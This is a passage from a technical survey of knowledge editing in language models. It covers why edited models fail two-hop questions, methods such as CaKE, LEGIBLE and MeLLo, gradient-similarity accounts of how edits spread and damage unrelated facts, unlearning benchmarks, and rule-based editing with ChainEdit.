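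Hase and colleagues agree with many of these criticisms but consider editing necessary, because models have to learn new facts over time and developers need control over individual beliefs. They also note that Pinter and Elhadad themselves describe continual training, another of the alternatives, as much like editing. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A developer who wants to remove a few hundred known errors does not need a method that can handle 100 million facts. Pinter and Elhadad accept editing as a way to study how models work, which is why Meng and colleagues developed ROME.

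## The head of state of a new country: facts a model can state but not use

Some consequences of an edit can be worked out without estimating the probabilities of an invented world, as was needed to decide whether Grace Stone Coates's new university should have made her a politician. Suppose a developer edits a model to make Clara, a Spanish citizen, a citizen of Japan instead. The head of state of Clara's country should now be the emperor of Japan. This answer follows from Clara's new citizenship and Japan's head of state, and the edited model can usually give both facts when asked for them separately. When asked the combined question, it may still name the king of Spain or simply answer "Japan".

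The combined question is a two-hop question, and Japan is its bridge, the entity that links the two facts.

### MQuAKE and the two-hop curse

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of such questions, built from chains of two to four Wikidata facts. One question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The creator is Andrew Stanton, his employer is Pixar, and Pixar's headquarters are in Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should change to Beijing.

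The researchers kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall individually. They counted a question as correct if the model answered any of three wordings correctly. After editing with ROME, GPT-J gave 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%. Before any editing, it had answered 40.5% of the original questions, so it often failed to combine even facts it had learned in training. A smaller dataset, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government. On this dataset, the model edited with ROME gave 100% of the edited facts but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions.

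A model may answer a real two-hop question correctly because its training text contained the combined answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out by inventing the facts. For example, they trained models on separate statements that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. They wrote 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 pairs, the training text also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

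All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the individual facts. They did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. The paper's original title called this the two-hop curse.

The curse is weaker when one of the facts comes from the model's original training, as Japan's head of state does in Clara's case. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about real things, for example that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala. The model correctly stated over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, well above chance. Models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt.

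### Which of the two facts is new

Shi (2026) points out in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that a two-hop question can test two quite different things, depending on which fact was edited. Suppose the question asks who is head of state of Clara's country. If the edit changes Clara's citizenship to Japanese, Japan is only an intermediate step, and the answer is the emperor, whom the edit never mentions. If Clara has always been Japanese and the edit gives Japan a new head of state, the answer is the name that the edit has just trained the model to produce.

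Questions where the new object is only the bridge, which are called bridge questions below, are much harder for a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuned models answered about 30% of them in Shi's tests, compared with 81% to 89% of the questions whose answer was the new object. Of the 300 two-hop MQuAKE cases in the main test of Qwen2.5-7B, 241 ended in the new object. A single score for all two-hop questions therefore mostly measures the easier task. (In RippleEdits, compositionality I consists entirely of bridge questions.)

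AlphaEdit has the opposite weakness. On the same model, it answered 58% of the questions correctly when only the first fact had changed, but 9% when only the second had. Like ROME, it changes what the model retrieves when it processes the edited subject's name, so an edit to Japan's head of state takes effect at the word "Japan", which does not appear in a question about Clara's country.

### Practising with the new fact

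One explanation for these failures is that an edit stores a fact without teaching the model to reason with it. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) began by studying how unedited models answer two-hop questions. On their account, early layers compute the bridge at the last token of a phrase such as "the country that Clara is a citizen of". Middle layers then carry it to the last token of the question, where later layers use it to find the answer.

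They tested this by changing the bridge partway through the computation. For example, in a question about the official currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, they replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Such replacements had the expected effect in 85% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 97% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Llama 3 8B failed to use certain bridges in any two-hop question, although it knew both facts. In these cases, the same method detected the bridge at the last token only 17.7% of the time, compared with 67.8% for questions the model answered correctly. When the bridge did appear there, it first appeared around layer 21 of 32 instead of layer 13, leaving the model few layers in which to use it. Copying the bridge to the last token by hand often corrected the answer.

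CaKE, their editing method, therefore uses a second language model to write practice questions for each new fact. In one question, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page that mentions the person's country of citizenship. It can only work out the answer, 6, by using the new citizenship. The page numbers are made up so that the practice doesn't reveal answers to the test. LoRA training on these questions and on plain statements of the fact raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MQuAKE's invented edits to 57.3%, compared with 27.6% for training on the fact alone and 17.6% for ROME.

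Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, get similar results without practice questions. Their method, MCircKE, looks for the model's reasoning circuit, the small set of connections between its parts that matter most for a given question. It compares the model's computation on a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country with its computation on the same question about Lionel Messi's country. It keeps the few thousand connections that affect the answer most and trains only the parts of the model they join. On GPT-J, MCircKE scored 59.3%, against 56.3% for CaKE and 23.2% for ROME. On the much smaller GPT-2 Large, it scored 50.4%, against 35.0% for CaKE. Adding CaKE's practice questions to MCircKE lowered its score there to 47.3%. However, the search starts from a two-hop question, so the editor has to choose in advance which second fact to prepare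 for.

Shi's results are stronger evidence against the need for practice. On 213 bridge questions from MQuAKE, CaKE did no better than fine-tuning on the new fact and six paraphrases of it. CaKE and fine-tuning scored 27% and 30% with Qwen2.5-7B, 34% and 30% with Llama 3 8B, and 31% and 30% with Qwen3-8B. CaKE did better only on questions whose answers were in its training text. The plain training in Yao and colleagues' comparison may have done badly partly because it lacked paraphrases.

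### The wrong layers, or too few of them

Another explanation is that the edit enters the model in the wrong place. If the layers that find Clara's country come after the layers that look up heads of state, the model identifies Japan too late to use it. He and colleagues copied each ROME edit into six layers, which raised accuracy on average. When the edit changed the second fact, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. But when it changed the first fact, as in Clara's case, the new object was the bridge, and accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

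Extra copies also make the new object, the bridge, more likely to displace the real answer. He and colleagues measured this by removing the bridge from the model's possible outputs and counting how many more answers became correct. Of the answers that were correct without the bridge, it had displaced 3.2% in the unedited model, 29.8% after one edit at layer 5, and 55.8% after six copies. The model in effect answers "Japan" because the edit has made that word so likely after any mention of Clara.

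In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem in individual neurons, each of which is one key and its value in a feed-forward block. They found that the bridge activates "query neurons", which a layer or two later activate "value neurons" that contribute to the answer. Disabling the 100 most important query neurons in a single layer reduced GPT-J's performance on two-hop questions by 46% or 62%, depending on the layer.

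Their method, ACE, edits the layers that contain both types of neuron. It averaged 58.2% on Qwen3-8B, while the next best method, ROME, averaged 28.8%. On GPT-J, ACE's lead was smaller (46.5% against 38.6% for MEMIT), and MEMIT did better when only one fact in the chain had changed (64.3% against 45.3%). Yang and colleagues do not report bridge questions separately, so it is unclear how much ACE would help with Clara.

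Storing two facts in the correct order of layers is not enough for a model to combine them, at least when both facts are new. Balesni and colleagues argue that if order were the only obstacle, a model that stored facts in random layers would still answer about half of its two-hop questions correctly, because half the pairs would happen to be in the right order. They also enforced the correct order by training Llama 3 8B on the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24. Accuracy on two-hop questions stayed near chance.

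### A word to produce or an entity to use

Balesni and colleagues suggest a different cause. Training on "Clara is a citizen of Japan" teaches the model to output the word "Japan". To find Japan's head of state, later layers need a representation of Japan that they can use as input, and the output and input representations may not match. The researchers tried to correct this by training the hidden state at the end of the first description either to predict the bridge or to resemble its input embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word before the first layer), but neither method helped.

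Shi agrees about the mismatch but argues that both corrections should have targeted the hidden state the model has when it processes the word "Japan" in ordinary text. To find out where the second step takes in its bridge, the country, Shi gave unedited models questions such as "The head of state of the country of citizenship of Clara is". At the last token of "the country of citizenship of Clara", Shi replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state for the country's name in "This is about [country]".

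Replacement in the early and middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, depending on the model, but replacement in late layers had little effect. Even when the question named the country, accuracy was only 22–34%, because the models did not know all of the second facts. A separate test, which blocked attention to the bridge from a given layer onwards, showed that Qwen2.5-7B had finished using the bridge by layer 24 of 28.

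Fine-tuning barely changes the hidden state in this range. At layer 24, Qwen2.5-7B's state for the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of the test questions before the edit, 38% after fine-tuning, and 37% after CaKE. The wrong answers are consistent with this. After an edit that moved gelato's origin to Portugal, the model edited with either method still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. After an edit that moved a band called the Fireballs to England, it answered "England" with either method when asked for the head of state.

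The most direct evidence comes from repairing the bridge after an edit. In each model edited by fine-tuning, CaKE or a related method, Shi replaced only the hidden state at the bridge with the original model's state for the new entity. Accuracy on bridge questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% on Qwen2.5-7B and reached 35–51% on the other two models. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement did not come from just disturbing the computation. The edited models could evidently still look up a head of state once they had a usable representation of the country.

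### Training the bridge directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce that representation by itself. The quantity that training reduces is:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the usual error in predicting the text of the new fact and its paraphrases. L_read compares two hidden states at the layer where the model finishes using the bridge. One, h, is the edited model's state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Clara". The other, e, is the original model's state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". L_read is the squared distance between them divided by the squared length of e:

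L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

If e is (3, 4) and h is (3, 2), the squared distance between them is 4 and the squared length of e is 25, so L_read is 4/25, or 0.16. On Qwen2.5-7B's test questions, the typical L_read was 0.70 before editing, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.16 after LEGIBLE.

L_keep limits side effects. For three other people, it penalises any change in the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes their country of citizenship. The weight w is 3. The edited model generates the descriptions itself, and training uses no two-hop questions.

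The table shows Shi's results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. The column for mixed questions includes questions whose answer is the new object. The last two columns show the share of facts the model knew before an edit that it still gave correctly afterwards.

| Method | Bridge questions | Mixed two-hop questions | Same relation, other subjects | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | – | – | – |
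| Fine-tuning | 30 | 71 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 27 | 75 | 39 | 82 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 19 | 98 | 99 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 83 | 66 | 92 |

LEGIBLE also did best on bridge questions with Llama 3 8B (62%), Qwen3-8B (63%) and Qwen2.5 14B (78%). On two-hop questions from Balesni and colleagues that combine an invented fact with a real one, Llama 3 8B scored 49% with LEGIBLE, compared with 17% with fine-tuning. The model could answer 67% of the questions when they named the real entity directly.

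A control experiment supports the choice of target. Shi kept everything else the same but trained the bridge towards the direction that makes the model output "Japan", and accuracy on bridge questions was only 22% to 23% across the three main models. Training the bridge towards the input embedding of "Japan" gave 25% to 27%.

These scores count an answer as correct if it appears anywhere in a short output. When Shi also rejected outputs that named the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE's score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71% to 50%, and the unedited model's from 54% to 35%. Comparing these two models is not quite fair, because the unedited model answers about Spain and the edited one about Japan, and one head of state may be better known than the other. Another test avoids this problem by using LEGIBLE to retrain the model on facts it already knew. Accuracy on the original questions rose from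 54% to 67%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 46%. The model therefore seems to have some knowledge of its own that it can state but not use, as happens with a badly edited fact.

The damage to neighbouring facts is still large. After an edit to Clara's citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B would get wrong about a third of the other citizenships it had answered correctly before. Llama 3 8B kept only 46% of such facts, and Qwen3-8B kept 62%. In a smaller test, protecting 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share Qwen2.5-7B kept from 64% to 80%. AlphaEdit did far less damage, and the edited model answered bridge questions about as well as the unedited one, so AlphaEdit may be the better choice for a single change to Clara's citizenship. But it rarely works when the changed fact comes second in the chain.

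Studies of artificial tasks also find that the representation of the bridge matters, though their results differ on where the fault is. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), training a model to repeat each bridge (given "Japan", output "Japan") was enough to make it combine separately learned facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports failures in which the lower layers form the bridge correctly, but the upper layers have learned only to turn it into an output. That would be a fault in the second step, which Shi found intact. The results may differ because Shi's models had learned their second facts long before the edit, from many kinds of text.

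### Writing out the steps

Fine-tuning has taught the model to produce the word "Japan" in the sentence "Clara is a citizen of Japan." If the model writes this sentence before it answers, "Japan" becomes part of the input it needs to answer, and the model processes it like any other mention of the country. This would explain why Balesni and colleagues' models did well with written reasoning but failed without it.

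Writing out the steps helped less in Zhong and colleagues' earlier tests, where it raised GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE from 7.4% to 19.9% after ROME edits and from 7.0% to 11.8% after MEMIT edits. GPT-J is a weak model by current standards, and a wrong first step leads to a wrong answer however well the model handles the second.

A model can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. It could place someone in Australia instead of Canada and still name the right head of state, because the two countries share a monarch. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter measure, hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is right.

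### Keeping edits outside the model

When a model answers step by step, its facts can also be edited without changing its weights. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed along with MQuAKE, stores each edit as a sentence in an external memory. When asked for the head of state of Clara's country, the model first writes the sub-question "What country is Clara a citizen of?" and answers "Spain" from its weights. A search program then finds the stored sentence most similar to the sub-question, in this case the edit that made Clara a citizen of Japan. The model checks whether the sentence contradicts its answer, changes "Spain" to "Japan" and writes the next sub-question, about Japan's head of state. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model keeps its own answer.

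With the edits for one question in memory, MeLLo scored 38.9% on GPT-J, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with written reasoning. With GPT-3.5, it scored 52.1%, but its score fell to 30.9% when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 questions. A larger memory makes the right sentence harder to find, and irrelevant sentences can also cause errors if they reach the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models can combine two statements in a prompt but tend to guess at random when it also contains distracting ones.

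More recent systems do better. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surrounds each edit with a small graph of facts that it might affect, taken from an external database and the model's own knowledge. A language model then writes a rule for updating the graph. A smaller model, trained to imitate GPT-4o's planning, splits the question into steps and tries to answer each one from both the graph and the edited fact. With Llama 3.1 8B, EchoEdit scored 68.6% on the corrected version of MQuAKE's invented edits and 89.4% on its real changes. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, which also leaves the model's weights unchanged, scored 58.2% and 81.7%. AlphaEdit scored 7.4% and 43.6%.

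Without the graph, EchoEdit's score on the invented edits fell to 32.8%, so much of its advantage comes from facts that the system looks up and corrects before the model answers. Some of those corrections are questionable. In one example, an edit changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii, and a rule then makes him an American citizen. This is reasonable for Hawaii, but the same rule would often be wrong elsewhere because many countries do not grant citizenship to everyone born there.

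### Specifying the answer and delivering it

Clara's case does not depend on a rule of that kind, because her citizenship and Japan's head of state together allow only one answer. The edited model can state both facts, and it can often combine them if it writes out the steps or if a researcher corrects one hidden state. The model therefore has the information it needs but does not combine it in time to answer correctly.

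An invented edit can still leave it unclear which other facts should change. MQuAKE assumes that everything else about the bridge entity stays the same, so James Watt still works for the University of Glasgow after becoming the creator of WALL-E. One could reasonably object that the creator of a character from a 2008 film cannot have worked in the eighteenth century. MQuAKE settles this by stipulation, much as a deduction anchor does.

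A logical theory could infer Clara's new head of state from her citizenship, although neither literature compares logical theories with language models on this point. The theory uses the same symbol for Japan in "Clara is a citizen of Japan" and "the head of state of Japan is the emperor", so a proof procedure can always combine the two. A language model can have one representation of Japan as a word to produce and another as a country to reason about, and an edit may change only the first. An influence relation like the one for Thielscher's lamp would not solve this problem, because no information about direction is missing.

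## Gradient similarity: changes that follow resemblance instead of logic

An edited model gets some consequences of an edit right and misses others that seem no harder. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of the unedited model that would predict the difference. On a poster about the work, Qin and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the actor Jet Li's citizenship from China to Singapore. The edited model correctly named the Singapore dollar as the currency of his country, but it still gave Chinese as the country's main language, where the expected answer was English. (Mandarin is one of Singapore's official languages, so this answer is not clearly wrong.)

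### Comparing two gradients

Their hypothesis is that facts stored in similar parameters change together. To estimate where a model stores a fact, they take a gradient like the one used in training, but of the probability of the fact's answer instead of the model's error. They then compare the gradients of two facts:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here qₓ and aₓ are the question and answer for the edited fact, q_y and a_y are those for the related fact, and ∇ is the gradient. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

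Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient for Li's citizenship is (3, 4). If the gradient for his currency is (4, 3), GradSim is 24/25, or 0.96. A training step of 0.003 on the first parameter and 0.004 on the second raises the probability of the citizenship answer by about 0.025 and that of the currency answer by about 0.024. If the gradient for his language is (4, −3), GradSim is 0 and the same step leaves the probability of the language answer unchanged.

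This arithmetic holds for small steps along the gradient. ROME and MEMIT make larger changes of a different form, so experiments are needed to test whether GradSim predicts their effects. It is also not entirely clear which answers to compare, because the paper's formula uses the answers from before the edit and the poster's worked example uses the new ones.

### How well GradSim predicts the spread of an edit

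Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on Llama 2 7B, and ROME on GPT-2 XL, mostly with the popular edits from RippleEdits. They scored each related question in three ways. The first score is the gain in the correct new answer's log probability, and the second divides this by the gain for the edited fact itself. The third is the share of 50 sampled answers that contained the correct one.

The table gives each score's correlation with GradSim. The first number in each cell is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The second is the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order.

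| Model, method and edits | Gain | Gain relative to the edited fact | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ROME, popular | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Llama, MEMIT, popular | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, popular | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
| Llama, ROME, recent | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.50 |

Most of these correlations are moderate to strong. The paper emphasises the highest, 0.85, but three of the four Pearson correlations for the relative gain are close to zero. Dividing by a very small gain produces extreme values, which may explain why the rank correlations are stronger.

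The points also form two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The clusters may also arise because the plot mixes four kinds of question. In subject aliasing and compositionality II, the correct answer is the new object, so the edit and the question both concern the probability of the same word. High GradSim could partly reflect this shared answer. The researchers plot the four kinds of question in different colours but do not report a separate correlation for each.

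They found no significant correlation on the questions whose answers should stay the same, and they take this as a sign that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge should change. However, their score counts gains as positive and losses as negative, so it could miss a tendency for edits to disturb similar facts in either direction.

### Negation, over-rippling and translation

If edits spread to facts that are stored similarly, they should sometimes reach facts that contradict the edit and miss facts that follow from it. Qin and colleagues looked for such cases using an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria.

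The edited models still completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". According to the researchers' fitted line, an edit that raised the log-probability of the new object by 20 raised it by about 19.5 in the negated sentence. The paper's abstract associates all three failures with very low GradSim, but in this case the gradients for the two sentences were very similar, so GradSim was high and the edit spread where it should not have.

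Over-rippling means giving the edit's new object as the answer to a related question. Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model answers "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For this question, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. The models that answered "Japan" when asked for Clara's head of state made the same kind of mistake.

The third failure is that edits transfer poorly between languages. Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, in one language and questioned it in the other. After the English edit, the model still gave DiCaprio's nationality as American when asked in Chinese. Accuracy in the second language was low in both directions, and most GradSim values were near zero, even though the English and Chinese sentences express the same fact and no inference is needed.

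Later work supports this account of the language failure. *CLM-Bench* (2026) found that Chinese and English edits produced weight changes nearly at right angles to each other. When it edited in both languages together, the resulting change pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the two separate changes (a cosine above 0.976), so editing a fact in two languages is much like making two edits.

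*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) measured the difference between the change a second language needs and the change an edit in the first language delivers. Even in the layers where this difference was smallest, about 90% of it was at right angles to the needed change. Strengthening the original edit would not correct that part.

### Correlation and cause

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that similar gradients cause edits to spread. GradSim describes the model before the edit, so the edit cannot have produced the similarity. But something else could produce both the similarity and the spread, such as two questions sharing a subject, similar wording or an answer. A direct test would make two gradients more or less similar without changing what the facts mean, and then repeat the edit.

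Negation and translation come closer to such a test than the overall correlation does. A negated sentence resembles the edit but contradicts it, while a translation has the same meaning but a very different gradient. In both cases, the outcome followed gradient similarity rather than meaning. This evidence is still observational, and negation and translation also change the wording.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* that a simpler measure predicts spread better than GradSim. It compares the two facts' hidden states at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the layers usually edited. They tested both measures on three models and five editing methods, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model, and recorded how much the unedited fact's output changed in any direction. Each measure's rank correlation with this change ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim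 and from 0.70 to 0.92 for the hidden-state measure.

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen pairs, because the researchers selected pairs to cover a wide range of changes. The paper also gives two different ranges for the correlation between hidden-state similarity and the overall change in output in Llama 3, 0.80 to 0.88 and 0.62 to 0.71, apparently for the same pairs. Baser and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational. For ROME, though, a known mechanism fits the evidence, since the update changes each value in proportion to the overlap between keys.

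### Damage to unrelated facts

Many facts that resemble each other inside a model have no logical connection. Baser and colleagues found that, of 11,427 facts in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's British citizenship had the most close neighbours. Its hidden state had a similarity above 0.7 with those of 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects.

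Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, asked whether such resemblance predicts damage better than factual connections do. They use "ripple effect" to mean only damage, and hold that an ideal edit would have none. They edited GPT-2 XL and tested it on a network of 30,319 triples. They then built a second network from the same triples, linking those with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them). They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a true sentence a lower probability.

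| Edits | Network | One link away | Two links away | Not connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by fine-tuning | factual | 5.8 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| 1, by fine-tuning | similarity | 11.0 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 200, by ROME | factual | 226.5 | 201.3 | 229.2 |
| 200, by ROME | similarity | 204.3 | 197.2 | 230.5 |

One fine-tuning edit damaged facts with no factual connection to it more than it damaged its direct factual neighbours. In the similarity network, it damaged the direct neighbours most. After 200 ROME edits, neither network predicted the damage, probably because the model had deteriorated overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that factual distance has no consistent relationship with damage. Their evidence for similarity is more mixed than they suggest, and it comes from one small model.

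They also tried to repair the damage by retraining the model on the facts most affected by an edit. Retraining on five facts lowered perplexity overall, but with ten facts it was slightly higher than with five, because each repair also edits the model.

### When close coupling helps and when it hurts

If both wanted and unwanted changes spread through resemblance, coupling facts more closely could help or hurt. In June 2026, Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J, counting wanted and unwanted changes separately. They divided the edits into three equal groups by how close the edited fact's key was to the keys of related facts.

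Damage to facts that should stay the same rose steadily as their keys got closer to the edited fact's key. Wanted changes were most common when the keys were moderately close, and could become less common when they were closer still, because a matrix needs large weights to map similar keys to very different values. Suppose the keys for Messi's club and his league differ by only 0.1, but the values for "Inter Miami" and the new league must differ by 2. The edited matrix then has to magnify the difference between the keys twentyfold. With a smaller change to the weights, both keys would retrieve nearly the same value, and the model might name Inter Miami as the league. This could be one source of over-rippling, though Huang and colleagues do not test that.

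Another measure was gradient similarity, restricted to the edited layer. Higher similarity was associated with more wanted changes for most of the methods, and its relationship with damage was weaker. A third measure was how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved were clustered. When the clusters were dense, edits did more damage without a comparable increase in wanted changes.

Huang and colleagues describe all these patterns as correlations, but they also built an editing method around them and tested it with parts removed. One part limits how much keys close to protected facts can change. Without it, scores on Llama 3 8B fell by 16 to 19 points for facts that should stay the same and by 1 to 2 points for facts that should change. Another part discourages very different values for similar keys. Removing it lowered scores by about 11 points for facts that should change and by 4 to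 5 points for the others. These results suggest that failing to change some facts and wrongly changing others need partly separate remedies.

### What disappears with an unlearned topic

Unlearning is training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a topic, for instance to keep it from helping someone make a biological weapon. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the loss extends. They started with 584 topics from a test of dangerous biological knowledge, found up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles related to each, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them. They tested Llama 3 8B on the resulting 352,961 questions before and after applying each of eight unlearning methods.

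Accuracy fell most on questions close to the removed topic and, for nearly all the methods, recovered as the questions became more distant. Two methods caused steep losses even on distant topics. Earlier tests of the same eight methods had found little loss because they used a general exam with few questions close to the removed topic. The researchers repeated the test on other model families with two of the methods and got nearly identical curves. How far the damage spreads therefore seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

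Performance fell much more on the original test questions than on new questions about closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave much of the underlying knowledge in place.

Unlearning a topic may require losing some related knowledge, because a model can sometimes use the harmless facts that remain to reconstruct what was removed. Contraction in AGM theory removes additional beliefs for a similar reason, though Rinberg and colleagues do not make this comparison. Other losses are incidental. For example, unlearning could suppress knowledge of two researchers together because their names often appear in the same texts, even if their work is unrelated.

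*RippleBench* measures distance by the similarity of articles, so it cannot separate necessary losses from incidental ones. For Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the closest article is about an album of the same name, and the article on its group of herbicides comes third. Rinberg and colleagues note that their distances do not represent logical or causal relationships.

### Declared dependence and shared parameters

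In Thielscher's system, a change spreads only along causal relationships derived from dependencies that a person has declared, whereas a weight edit in a neural network can affect any fact that uses the changed parameters. This contrast does not appear in either literature, but it helps explain how an edit can both miss a direct consequence and damage an unrelated fact.

Parameter sharing does match logical dependence to some extent. Qin and colleagues' correlations come from questions whose answers ought to change, and many of those answers did become more likely. Huang and colleagues found that gradient similarity is more strongly associated with wanted changes than with damage, which also suggests that training makes some dependent facts share parameters. An editing method could use this match, but it would still need another way to catch cases like the negated sentence, where high similarity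 leads to the wrong answer.

GradSim is also symmetric between two facts, whereas Thielscher's influence relation runs only from switch to lamp. A model that had learned about the circuit might have similar gradients for "switch 1 is closed" and "the lamp is on". That similarity would give no reason to expect an edit to the switch fact to affect the lamp fact more than the reverse. The actual effects could differ, since they also depend on gradient size and the editing method, but neither has to follow the direction of cause and effect.

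## Training on the consequences as well as the fact

The consequences of an edit don't reliably follow from it, so an editor can work them out beforehand and train them into the model too. For Messi's transfer, the editor would change his league along with his club. Dong and colleagues built ChainEdit to automate this with rules that link one fact to another.

### One edit becomes two

In ChainEdit's worked example, Alice's mother is Rose, and an edit changes Alice's father to Carol. An ordinary edit changes only the father, so the model still gives Rose as the mother. ChainEdit applies the rule that a person's mother is the spouse of their father. It has the model complete "The spouse of Carol is" and gets "Mary". An editing method such as MEMIT then writes both the original edit and the new triple, (Alice, mother, Mary), into the model together.

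The rules come from Wikidata. A program samples 10,000 triples for each relation it covers and looks for other routes, up to three links long, between the two items in each triple. For instance, a person's nationality is often the country of the city where they were born. Routes that occur often enough become candidate rules, 3,120 in all. The program then turns each candidate into a sentence and asks a language model how generally it holds. About 180 rules pass, all rated "True" or "Usually True".

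On Llama 3 8B, ChainEdit raised the RippleEdits score for logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7% with MEMIT and from 23.7% to 65.7% with LoRA. MEMIT's success on the edited fact itself fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because it handles several edits to one subject badly. For example, edits to Alice's father and mother both change the value for the same key. An improved version of MEMIT avoided most of this loss and scored 71.0% for logical generalization on questions that relied only on facts the model already had.

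These gains depend on how well the rules match the test. Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the relations in RippleEdits, and they searched the same database that supplied the benchmark's facts. Scores on chained questions, which the rules do not target, rose much less, from 34.3% to 37.4% with MEMIT and from 41.7% to 51.0% with LoRA.

### Where the direction comes from

Training on a list of consequences resembles writing every indirect effect into an action law, though neither literature makes the comparison. Thielscher objects that the number of such laws can double with each added switch. His objection applies only weakly here, because an action law must cover every state in which someone might act, while an editor changes one model at one time and needs only the consequences that follow from what that model holds then. ChainEdit also keeps its rules separate from its edits, so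 a new rule does not require rewriting old ones.

In this respect, the rules are closer to Thielscher's causal relationships. The rule about mothers becomes two instructions. If someone's father changes, the new father's spouse becomes their mother. If a father's spouse changes, the new spouse becomes the mother of his children. Neither instruction changes anyone's father when their mother changes. Together, the instructions therefore add a direction that the rule lacks, much as Thielscher's influence pairs would if they led from father to mother and from spouse to mother.

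The second instruction is reasonable if the edit corrects a mistake about whom a man married. If the edit records that he has remarried, the instruction wrongly changes who his children's mother is. So a rule that usually holds in a database at one moment can be a poor way to predict what an event changes.

When a rule permits two opposite changes, as when an edit makes siblings of two people with different fathers, ChainEdit leaves the choice to the user. Huang and colleagues add a way to decline an edit. Before changing any weights, their program calculates a new value for the edited fact and for each derived fact, and tests whether these values would make the model produce the intended words. If the edited fact or too many derived facts fail, the program does not change the model. This test can catch a set of changes that the model would store badly, but it does not check whether the new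 facts contradict one another.

Researchers must also choose how far to follow the consequences. ChainEdit applies its rules to the requested edit, while Thielscher's procedure continues until every constraint is satisfied. If Mary has other children, they should become Alice's siblings or half-siblings, but inferring this would require applying rules to a derived fact. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the set of rules expands. They keep only rules that hold in most cases, which excludes those that hold only under particular conditions.

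### Consequences written by the model

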